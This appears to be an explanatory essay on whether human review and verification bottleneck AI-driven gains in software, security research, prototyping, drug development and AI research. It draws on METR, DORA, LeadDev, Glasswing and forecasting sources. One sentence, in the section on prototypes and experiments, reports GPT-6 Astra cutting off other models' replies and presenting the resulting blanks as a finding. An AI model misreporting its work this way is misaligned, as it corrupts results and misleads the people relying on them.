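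METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. For example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, two of them take one hour each and the other eight take nine hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps the first two tasks out of the trial, the total for the rest falls from 80 hours to 72, and the measured saving is only 10%.

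METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more people drop out. Task times were also hard to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. If someone supervises two agents for an hour and records an hour for each task, AI looks half as fast as it was.

The true benefit was therefore probably larger than the estimates, but the data can't show by how much. A re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to account for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI.

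Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers instead. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, according to a summary by Angels Den, an investors' site. Both answers can be true if, for example, AI helps a researcher quickly build an interactive dashboard that might not have been worth building by hand. However, about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and the first trial had shown how badly developers can misjudge their own speed.

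METR's latest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026), gave every participant AI, which avoided the problem of people refusing to work without it. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the pilot compared two AI models, it doesn't show how much either improves on working without AI. The task was also easy to check, since anyone can time the program. The better model might save a smaller share of the time on work that needs more review.

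### More changes, less stable releases

Experiments like METR's measure single tasks. Larger datasets cover whole teams, but they can't separate the effect of AI from other differences between teams that use it a lot and those that don't.

Google's research group DORA surveys software workers every year about *throughput*, how quickly and efficiently their teams deliver software, and *instability*, which reflects how often releases go wrong. In 2024, heavier AI use was associated with lower throughput. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 responses, found that heavier use was now associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. DORA's explanation is that teams have adapted for speed, but the systems around them can't yet manage the faster pace safely.

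If checking limits productivity, using more AI should lead to more instability, because a team that writes more code than it can check will release more mistakes. But the survey answers could also be explained by less cautious teams both using more AI and releasing more carelessly. People who used more AI also reported better organisational performance, according to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025).

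Data from teams' tools avoid the problem of self-reports, but most come from companies with something to sell. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* describes the firm's own finding that AI assistants were associated with 21% more completed tasks and 98% more merged pull requests, while organisation-wide measures of delivery stayed flat. These figures imply about 64% more pull requests per completed task. Developers may have split their work into smaller pieces or needed more follow-up fixes. In either case, the increase in merged pull requests greatly overstates the increase in completed work.

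The averages also hide large differences between teams. CircleCI runs automated builds and tests for software companies, and its 2026 report covers more than 28 million of these runs. daily.dev's summary, *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, reports that average throughput rose 59% in a year, but most of the increase came from the top 5% of teams. The median team's activity on feature branches, where developers work on a change before merging it, rose only 15%.

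InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in Atlassian's yearly survey, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26%. Managers said they spent more time than developers did managing and correcting AI output. The fall is hard to interpret, because tools that were improving are unlikely to have lost most of their benefit within a year. Developers who now always use AI may no longer remember clearly how long things took without it, or more of the saved time may now go into checking.

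### What reviewers say

In a November survey by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, 45% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe named the capacity to review code as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies believe that review is their main problem.

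Half of the respondents said the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI, and 67% said pull requests had become larger. If a team gets 25% more pull requests and each takes 20% longer to read, eight hours of reviewing becomes 12. More respondents said review had become slower (38%) than faster (25%).

People still do most of the reviewing, but often not very thoroughly. Although 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-written code, 58% understand what a change is for but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that it runs and passes the tests. Reviews by that 11% add little, because code that fails silently also passes the tests.

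The survey also found that 47% of respondents work for organisations where AI agents review code they wrote themselves. This arrangement is the most likely to leave the writer and the reviewer with the same misunderstanding. According to 74% of respondents, a person always or usually verifies the problems that an AI reviewer flags. These checks catch false alarms, but not mistakes that the AI fails to flag.

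CodeRabbit's engineers ship most low-risk changes without human review. The company tracks how many defects each engineer introduces, and brings back human review for anyone who ships risky changes without requesting a review. This policy saves reviewers' time for the changes where a mistake would do the most damage, but it depends on knowing which changes are risky. In the survey, 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look.

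### Security flaws found faster than people can fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. The company also scans open-source software itself and publishes the results. Its records, which Anthropic (2026) summarised on November 2, show where unfinished work accumulates.

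| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without a review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, so a low success rate doesn't explain most of this backlog. But they prioritize the most serious findings, and the rate for the rest could be different. A confirmed finding can also be a flaw that someone has already reported or that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

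Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that about 6,000 findings had been reviewed in six months. At that pace, the firms would need more than two and a half years to review the 31,590 findings they hadn't reviewed by November, even if the models found nothing new.

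The security company VulnCheck judges the project much more harshly. It counts only 217 flaws as fixed, the number marked "fixed" among the 7,349 findings in Anthropic's public ledger. Of the rest, 4,866 were reported but not marked as fixed, 193 were not yet reported, 1,654 were duplicates and 419 were withdrawn, according to VulnCheck's count in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the models added 11,813 findings between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

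The figure of 15 makes repair look slower than it was. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's own total includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. That total was 421 in September, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so it had risen by 208 by November. There were still more than 50 new findings for every new patch.

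More than half of the reports in the ledger had been added since September, which left maintainers little time to act on them. The figures exclude fixes that companies such as Microsoft make to their own software. VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

The ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. Garrity expects the problem to grow, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else will find and fix the same flaw. Sorting the queue by the model's severity estimates doesn't help much. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

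Anthropic now sends findings straight to maintainers who ask for them. By November it had sent 3,225 without outside review, warning that some might be wrong. This shortens Anthropic's queue by moving the checking to the maintainers. Cornelißen's own project instead checks every AI finding and adds evidence that a maintainer can reproduce before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, a much higher rate than Glasswing's, but the project's scale is about 40 times smaller.

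### Teams that became much faster

The speedup in translating Bun into Rust was much larger than the 1.37-fold speedup in the example. The translation took 11 days, while Sumner estimated that three engineers would have needed a year. That is about 33 times faster, not counting the security reviews and further testing after the merge.

By Amdahl's law, the work that AI didn't speed up was then at most about 3% of the original job, compared with 70% of the week in the example. That is plausible for a translation, because the old code and tests already defined what the new version should do. The saving therefore doesn't apply directly to new products, but it shows that checking and planning aren't always most of the work in a software project.

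From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

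This estimate bears more directly on ordinary work than the translation of Bun does, because research at an AI company involves much planning and judgment. But it is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold if the analysis includes other companies' models. It also relies heavily on tasks with clear answers, where checking is easiest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't judge that evidence for themselves.

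### Other reasons for small gains

Checking may not be the main reason some teams have gained little. In the example, 29.2 hours of work remain after the writing speeds up, of which "other work" takes 20 and checking takes eight. Eliminating checking would raise the gain from 1.37-fold to 1.89-fold, while halving the other work would raise it to 2.08-fold. Even in the LeadDev survey, more than half of respondents named something other than review as their biggest bottleneck.

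Unclear requirements may also limit productivity. If a customer can't say what a feature should do, an agent can build the wrong one faster. Some of this may show up as a review problem. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, says in Kerner's article that product managers used to sort ideas carefully because engineers' time was expensive. Now that anyone can turn an idea into code, reviewers receive changes that nobody has decided the product needs. Hiring more reviewers would clear that queue, but choosing ideas more carefully before they are coded would cost less.

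Coordination takes time too. A new feature may need agreement from another team or approval from the legal department, and writing the code faster doesn't shorten these waits. Much of what a team knows is also unwritten. The developers in METR's first trial complained that the AI didn't know which odd-looking lines of code had to stay because older data depended on them.

Slow adoption is a less convincing explanation if it only means that developers don't use the tools, because Dubach puts the share who use them at 93%. Inexperience didn't seem to explain METR's 2025 result either, since developers who already knew Cursor were slowed down about as much as the rest. But a company can give everyone an agent without changing its approval process, its release schedule or a test suite that takes hours to run. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, describes AI as an amplifier, which would help explain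 why a small group of teams made most of the gains in CircleCI's data.

A team can tell which explanation applies by looking at where unfinished work accumulates. If changes wait days for a reviewer, faster reviews will increase output. If reviewers are waiting for changes, the delay lies earlier, perhaps in deciding what to build. Glasswing's records show tens of thousands of findings waiting for reviewers and thousands more waiting for maintainers. Many software teams couldn't produce similar records, since 24% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track no measure of code review, and only 22% said they count the defects that reach users.

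## Prototypes and experiments

People build a prototype to answer a question, such as whether customers can use a new booking page. Mistakes in a prototype are often cheap because few people use it and nobody has to keep it. Suppose a hidden fault loses 1% of bookings, and each lost booking costs $50. In a trial with 20 customers making one booking each, the expected loss is $10. In a product that takes 10,000 bookings a month, it is $5,000 a month.

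A fault matters if it changes the answer. If a prototype's page takes ten seconds to load, customers may dislike a good idea because the program is slow. This risk is greater for experiments than for most prototypes, because an experiment produces only an answer. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-6 Astra cut off other models' replies and reported the resulting blanks as a finding, which ruined the whole experiment.

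### How much faster prototyping has become

In slides for a 2025 lecture at Stanford, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who leads the start-up studio AI Fund, estimated that AI makes writing and maintaining production software "50% faster?" and building prototypes "10x faster!". He advised teams to build 20 prototypes to see what works, and called user feedback the "new bottleneck".

These are one practitioner's impressions. In a talk that June, transcribed by xiyuanyang-code in *Andrew Ng*, Ng estimated the gain for production software at 30–50% and said that rigorous figures were hard to find. He expected a larger gain on prototypes because a stand-alone prototype needs little connection to older software and data, and doesn't have to be reliable, secure or able to serve many users. Ng lets his teams write insecure code as long as it runs only on their own laptops, and tells them to fix it before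 they share the program.

Nobody appears to have measured the speed of building throwaway prototypes. The nearest figures are for simple tasks in new projects. INNOQ (2026), a software consultancy, describes a study whose participants reported gains of 35–40% on such tasks. A 2025 conference talk summarised by AI Engineer also reported the largest gains on simple work in new projects, and only 0–10% on complex work in existing ones. Both results are far below a tenfold gain, but they concern software people meant to keep, and the tools have improved since.

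*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. After adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

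A tenfold speedup is therefore believable for producing code, but much less so for finishing work. The study can't settle Ng's claim because it mainly covers public projects and misses prototypes that stay on a laptop. AI also tends to write longer code, which inflates the figure for code output.

### Whether it runs and whether anyone wants it

The maker of a prototype can see within minutes whether it runs. Finding out whether the idea is any good takes users, time or a market, and faster coding doesn't speed that up.

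In *How to Get User Feedback to Your AI Products*, Ng lists ways to get feedback, from showing the product to three friends to running a trial inside an existing product. He thinks the slower methods are probably more accurate. The table uses his rough waiting times, converted to working days, and the assumption that AI cuts the time to build a prototype from ten days to one.

| Source of feedback | Wait | Whole round before AI | Whole round with AI | Gain |
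|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 friends or colleagues | 0.5 days | 10.5 days | 1.5 days | 7-fold |
| 10 friends or colleagues | 2 | 12 | 3 | 4-fold |
| 100 volunteer testers | 5 | 15 | 6 | 2.5-fold |
| 1,000 users | 10 | 20 | 11 | 1.8-fold |
| Trial in an existing product | about 30 | 40 | 31 | 1.3-fold |

A team that wants the full benefit of fast building therefore tends to use the fastest feedback, which is the least accurate. Ng still recommends starting with the quick methods. They carry almost no risk, and a confused friend can suggest an improvement that a statistical comparison of two versions would not reveal.

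Teams that build quickly also risk not thinking about what to build. For *Vibe Coding in Product Teams*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 designers, engineers, managers and others who used AI to turn written descriptions into working programs. They found faster iteration, but also a tension between getting a design right and deciding what it was for. A polished prototype can easily pass a check of its design even when it is the wrong thing to build.

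App stores give some idea of what happens when building speeds up but demand doesn't grow. Demirer and colleagues found that new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

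The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which. They weren't all failures. If releases doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 a month while those shares changed, the number of apps with even a small audience (at least ten ratings) would have risen by a third, from 10,500 to 14,000.

### Choosing the best of many with a noisy score

Ng's 20 prototypes are useful only if somebody can tell which is best. Suppose each has a true quality, which nobody sees, and a score, which might be the average opinion of three friends. Suppose also that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), measured in standard deviations from the average, with correlation *r* between them. The scores rank the prototypes perfectly when *r* = 1 and no better than chance when *r* = 0.

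The quality of a prototype can then be written as

quality = *r* × score + noise

where the noise averages zero whatever the score. Picking the highest of *n* scores gives an expected score of *E*ₙ, the average maximum of *n* random draws from the bell curve. The noise contributes nothing on average, so the expected quality of the chosen prototype is

*r* × *E*ₙ

*E*ₙ is about 1.87 for 20 draws and 1.16 for five. The winner among 20 prototypes judged at *r* = 0.3 is therefore expected to be 0.56 standard deviations above average, better than about 71% of prototypes. The winner among five judged at *r* = 0.9 is expected to be 1.05 standard deviations above average, better than about 85%.

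| Prototypes | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 1.68 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 2.92 |

It would take more than 2,000 prototypes judged at *r* = 0.3 to match five judged at *r* = 0.9, because *E*ₙ grows very slowly with the number of prototypes, while the gain is directly proportional to *r*.

The values of *r* are invented, and the bell curve may understate the gain from large batches. If a few ideas are far better than the rest, as in some kinds of research, extra attempts are worth more. But 20 versions of one idea from the same agent may differ very little. If their quality varies half as much as that of 20 separate ideas, the gain from choosing among them is half as large.

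A weak score can still help a team decide what to test properly. Suppose a team scores 20 prototypes with a measure that correlates with true quality at *r* = 0.3, keeps the top five, and tests those with users at *r* = 0.9. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, the winner is about 1.4 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.05 when the team tests five at random. Both approaches use the same amount of user testing.

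Feedback can also improve the judge. In *How to Get Through the Product Management Bottleneck*, Ng describes a debate over which of four features users would prefer. His team surveyed about 1,000 people, and the results contradicted his instinct. He prefers to study why he was wrong and use the corrected picture of users in later decisions, rather than simply follow the survey. In the formula, this raises *r* for every later batch. The advice assumes that the expert learns from the evidence, and someone who trusts their instinct too much could use the same argument to dismiss a survey they don't like.

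### When a prototype becomes a product

Putting off the careful checks makes sense when most prototypes will never be released. Suppose it costs $10,000 to make one program fit for release, including security work and proper tests. Doing this for all 20 would cost $200,000, while doing it only for the winner would cost $10,000. The saving depends on somebody paying that $10,000 even though the prototype already seems to work and customers like it.

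If nobody does, the risks of a false pass return in full. Wong (2026), in *Why AI apps fail in production*, recounts how Addy Osmani of Google ran ten agents at once on a personal project, switching between them and pushing their code after only a quick look at a preview. Hidden problems built up, and two apps broke badly because the changes weren't properly isolated. A quick preview is a reasonable check on something disposable, but these apps had to keep working.

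YouTube runs its prototypes separately from the servers that viewers depend on, and the prototypes can read approved live data but can't alter it. When an idea succeeds, the engineers throw away the AI-written code and write a production version, using the prototype as a blueprint. According to Wong, vetting an idea used to take several quarters, but several prototypes, including YouTube Recap, have now reached user research within weeks.

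Wong says that only 5% of AI prototypes reach production and calls the 95% failure rate "the strategy", but gives no source for the figure. Wong also works for Google, which sells the prototyping tool that YouTube uses. Still, the account shows how a company can take advantage of cheap failure without exposing its users to it. However, engineers write the successful programs twice, so the tenfold gain applies only to the first version.

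### Simulation as a screen

Quick checks can also miss failures in physical designs. An engineer can have an agent design 1,000 metal brackets and simulate each under load overnight. But the simulation may leave out flaws in the metal or how the bracket will be fixed to a wall, so somebody still has to make the most promising ones and try to break them.

The simulation also overestimates the quality of the bracket it selects, because many of the highest scores belong to designs that benefit from its errors. With *r* = 0.6, the highest-scoring of 20 brackets has an expected score of 1.87 and an expected quality of 1.12. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the figures are 3.24 and 1.94. The larger search finds a better bracket, but the score overestimates its quality by 1.30 standard deviations instead of 0.75.

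A reader's comment on Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, suggests checking how far to trust such a ranking by testing two or three lower-ranked candidates alongside the top ones in every round. If, over many rounds, 30% of the top-ranked molecules work and so do 28% of the lower-ranked ones, the ranking adds almost nothing. The check uses some laboratory time on candidates that look worse, but without it nobody learns whether they are worse. This matters more as AI proposes more candidates, because the laboratory can test a smaller share of them and uses the ranking to choose which.

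### Rentosertib

Drug development has the most demanding final check of any example here. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule.

In a July announcement, Insilico Medicine (2026) says its programmes take 12 to 18 months on average to reach a candidate ready for preclinical development, compared with a usual 2.5 to 4 years. Each programme makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules, after computers have done much of the screening. This saves time, but the comparison with the usual timeline is the company's own.

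Tests in people have been slower. In a Phase 2a trial, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. That is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

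Insilico Medicine (2026) dosed the first patient in the Phase 3 trial in September. It plans to enrol 320 patients and treat each for 52 weeks to test whether the benefit is real and lasts. The last patient to enrol also needs the full 52 weeks, so the trial can't finish before late 2027. Even if AI could design the next such drug in an afternoon, it would save at most the 12 to 18 months that design takes now.

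More than 90% of drugs that enter clinical trials fail, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *AI制药“快”与“慢”成行业焦点，英矽智能Rentosertib完成III期临床首例患者入组给药* (2026). It also reports that experts at a September forum said faster design doesn't raise the success rate by itself, and that more candidates put more pressure on laboratories and hospitals. At a 10% success rate, ten drugs must enter trials, on average, for each one approved, however many molecules the computer proposed. If better screening doubled the success rate, five would be enough.

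### Making the real test cheaper

AI could also improve the tests. A simulation that matches reality more closely has a higher *r*, and raising *r* from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the gain from a batch of any size. Automated laboratories can then speed up testing of the candidates that pass.

Blekhman's essay describes a start-up called Capable, which says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. It built its own facility for testing on mice, got its procedures approved in advance, and kept vets and researchers on standby. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs, which Blekhman takes as evidence that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory rather than from AI. That seems right, but the example also shows that slow tests can sometimes be made faster, and a company with many candidates has more reason to spend money on doing so.

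Some delays are harder to remove. Mice used to study certain diseases have to grow old before an experiment can show anything, and recruiting patients with a rare condition can take years. A robot can't shorten a 52-week trial to 24 hours, because the trial measures how patients are doing after a year.

Researchers can sometimes use an early sign instead, such as a change in proteins linked to scarring. This is another noisy score, and it saves time only to the extent that it predicts what happens to patients later. In the Phase 2a trial of rentosertib, those proteins changed as the company had hoped, but the company still has to run the year-long trial.

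## What the argument implies for AI forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress start from METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes about half the time. A 50% success rate is much more useful when failures are easy to find, so the effort needed to check the work affects how soon AI can take it over.

### How a time horizon becomes a date

A forecaster needs the current horizon *h*, its doubling time *D*, and the horizon *H* at which AI would reach some milestone. If the trend continues, the wait is

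*D* × log₂(*H*/*h*)

Cotra extrapolated the trend in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent growth looked faster, so she guessed 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. By November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, at the optimistic end of her range.

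In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, applied the method in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* to the milestone at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. They set the target at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought the milestone required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Together with faster growth and new data, it moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

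The required success rate can matter even more than the required task length. The table starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours, which doubles every 3.6 months. It uses two formulas from the section on human review, Ord's with a constant failure rate and Hamilton's with a declining one (*κ* = 0.7).

| Success rate needed | Horizon now (Ord) | Horizon now (Hamilton) | Wait until it reaches 40 hours |
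|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours | none |
| 80% | 13 hours | 8 hours | 6–8 months |
| 98% | 70 minutes | 15 minutes | 18–26 months |

A user who needs a 98% success rate therefore waits about two years longer than one who can work with 50%. This estimate is rough because there is little data to support either formula at such high rates.

### When 50% is enough

A 50% success rate is often enough when a check is quick and accurate. If an agent is copying an existing program, tests expose a failed copy, and the user wastes only some computing time. If a person has to check the work, the success rate must exceed the review share, which is the review time divided by the time the task takes to do. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful on a task that takes a day to do and an hour to review, but not on an analysis that a reviewer can confirm only by redoing most of it. If an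 agent issues refunds that nobody checks, its owner may need to use the 98% row.

Retrying helps less than the 50% figure suggests because, as Greenblatt notes in his post for Redwood Research, a 50% horizon mostly reflects differences between tasks, not random failure on each one. But those differences also offer a way to avoid checking everything. If a company can learn which kinds of task an agent always gets right, it can hand over only those and check a small sample. This works if the company can tell in advance which tasks the agent will get right. If the difference is a detail buried in old code, nobody will know which group a task belongs to until someone checks the result.

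### Greenblatt's revised forecast

In early 2026 Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He counts research as fully automated if a company would slow down by only about 5% after losing all its human researchers. He calls his estimates unstable.

One of his main reasons was the roughly 20-fold gap between the time horizon on easily checked software tasks and the horizon on METR's tasks. He thinks a gap of more than 100-fold is plausible. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 20-fold gap equals about 16 months of progress. He also estimated that the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's. The gap was far larger in the comparison with OpenAI's and Google's own data in the section on human review, though that was at a success rate of 80%.

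Greenblatt expects progress on easily checked tasks to speed up as agents get better at repairing their mistakes. An agent that notices and fixes every mistake can keep working indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the last. Easy checks let agents reach that point sooner.

Easily checked tasks were only one reason he doubled the probability. New models from Anthropic and OpenAI had also beaten his expectations, and he expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026. He also saw large gains from improving the software that directs the agents.

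### Which AI research is cheap to check

Greenblatt doesn't think agents can automate AI research just by doing the easily checked parts, because most of the research isn't easily checked. His post sorts the work roughly as follows.

| Type of work | Cheap to check? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a faster version of an exactly specified experiment or model design | Yes | Its output can be compared with a slow version known to be right |
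| Well-specified internal tools | Yes | The specification says what they must do |
| Trying out prompts and agent software | Yes, with a good, cheap benchmark | The benchmark gives a score |
| Very small training experiments | Some of them | Results are cheap, but useful ones may need good ideas |
| Building environments in which models train | Unclear | A flawed environment is hard to spot, and nobody knows how much harm it does |
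| Collecting and processing data | Unclear | Greenblatt doesn't say |
| Speeding up a full-scale training run | Often not | Confirming that the result is correct and efficient takes expensive experiments |
| Finding new research methods | Usually not | The test is expensive, or people need judgment to design and interpret it |

He expects very good performance on the easy-to-check parts to speed up research moderately before something else limits the company's progress. By Amdahl's law, if those parts made up 30% of the work and agents did them instantly, research would go about 1.4 times as fast.

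The gain could be larger in two ways. Agents vastly better than people at small experiments might find improvements that currently require large ones. Greenblatt also believes that much of today's progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so agents with mediocre judgment could help a great deal by working fast while people supply the ideas. He considers it harder for agents to use expensive experiments more efficiently than the best human researchers do, and in early 2026 he thought they were at least several years away from that.

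### The economic version

Catalini and colleagues extend the argument from AI research to the whole economy. Their model sorts tasks into four kinds by the cost of automating them and the cost of verifying the results. Tasks that are cheap to automate are in a "safe industrial zone" if the results are affordable to verify, and in a "runaway risk zone" if they are not. People keep the tasks that are hard to automate, whether or not anyone can verify the results.

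In the model, automation keeps getting cheaper, but people have a fixed amount of time and often have to wait for feedback. The share of agents' work that people can verify therefore shrinks.

The amount of checking people can do limits the value of the agents' work. As a simplified example, suppose people can carry out 1,000 checks a week and each result needs one. If agents produce 2,000 results a week, people can verify half of them. If agents produce 100,000, people can still verify only 1,000, or 1%.

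Catalini and his co-authors don't expect companies to leave the remaining 99,000 results unused. Suppose an unchecked result earns its owner $100 and has a 5% chance of doing $5,000 of damage to somebody else. The owner gains by using it, but the expected damage is $250, so the expected net loss to society is $150. In this model, a shortage of checking may not slow the use of AI at all. It can lead to rapid growth in measured output, along with hidden damage that appears later.

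The number of people who can check agents' work may also shrink. People learn to judge work by doing routine work, so a company that gives all its routine work to agents trains fewer future experts. Meanwhile, its current experts turn what they know into training data for the systems that will replace them.

The limit depends on two assumptions that don't always hold. The first is that a person must check each result separately, as in the example, but one test suite or one carefully read theorem statement can be enough to check thousands of candidates. The second is that the value of each checked result stays the same. If agents take on larger jobs, the same 1,000 checks could cover results worth ten times as much, as long as the time per check doesn't grow in proportion.

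The paper argues that the limit need not be permanent, because companies and governments can expand verification through better monitoring tools, training for human experts, and rules that make companies pay for the damage they cause. Its pessimistic outcome follows if they don't. Its claim that AI checking AI creates false confidence matters more for forecasts, because reliable AI reviewers would remove most of the dependence on human time. The results in the section on AI checking showed large gains on some tasks and almost none on others.

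### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, covers the research tasks that OpenAI's staff hand to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the estimated share of tasks agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

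These gains weaken the case for a checking bottleneck, because fewer failures mean fewer checks for each right answer. With a review share of 20% and free computing, the cost of a right answer on the longer tasks would have fallen from 154% of the cost of doing the job by hand in March to 57% in October, making these tasks clearly worth delegating. But the mix of tasks also changed, so researchers may simply have learned what to delegate. That would still help them, because a user who knows where the agent succeeds has less to check.

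*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. The difference probably has more to do with how hard the work is than with how hard it is to check. Engineers can time inference code and compare its output with that of an older version, so it should be one of the easier things to check, while a monitoring agent that overlooks a problem gives no sign of it. The results therefore leave open whether checking is a bottleneck.

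OpenAI's researchers still do a lot of supervising. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers an earlier OpenAI report, notes that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months had needed at least one human intervention. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent four hours a day checking would have about five minutes for each hour of agent work. That may be plenty for an experiment that produces a single number, but it is very little for a large change to shared code. Some researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop".

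None of these figures shows how long researchers spent checking each result, which a test of the argument would need. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. That suggests the agents are worth having even with the supervision they need, although the question was hypothetical.

### Choosing experiments

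To do research by themselves, agents must decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight AI research tasks. The model being tested described an experiment in words, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model then planned the next one. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt set the standard.

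The measure compares how much computing an expert and a model each need to reach the weaker of their two final scores. If the expert needs 20 hours on a graphics processor and the model needs 10, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Scores on this measure have doubled every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results, regardless of computing used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

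Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to verify, and scoring a solution typically took less than ten minutes. To see how much this mattered, they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, so the models had to judge their own progress. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, either fall could be due to chance. The comparison with experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their scores.

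If the drops in efficiency are real, they support the claim that models depend on checks that need few resources, but they weaken the claim that this is a lasting limit. Both models lost a similar proportion of their efficiency without the score. If that proportion stays the same, models without a score improve as fast as models with one and are only a little behind. A model whose efficiency is halved is one doubling behind on the trend, or about three months.

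Opus 5.0 also found better substitutes for the missing score. It often built tests from public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly.

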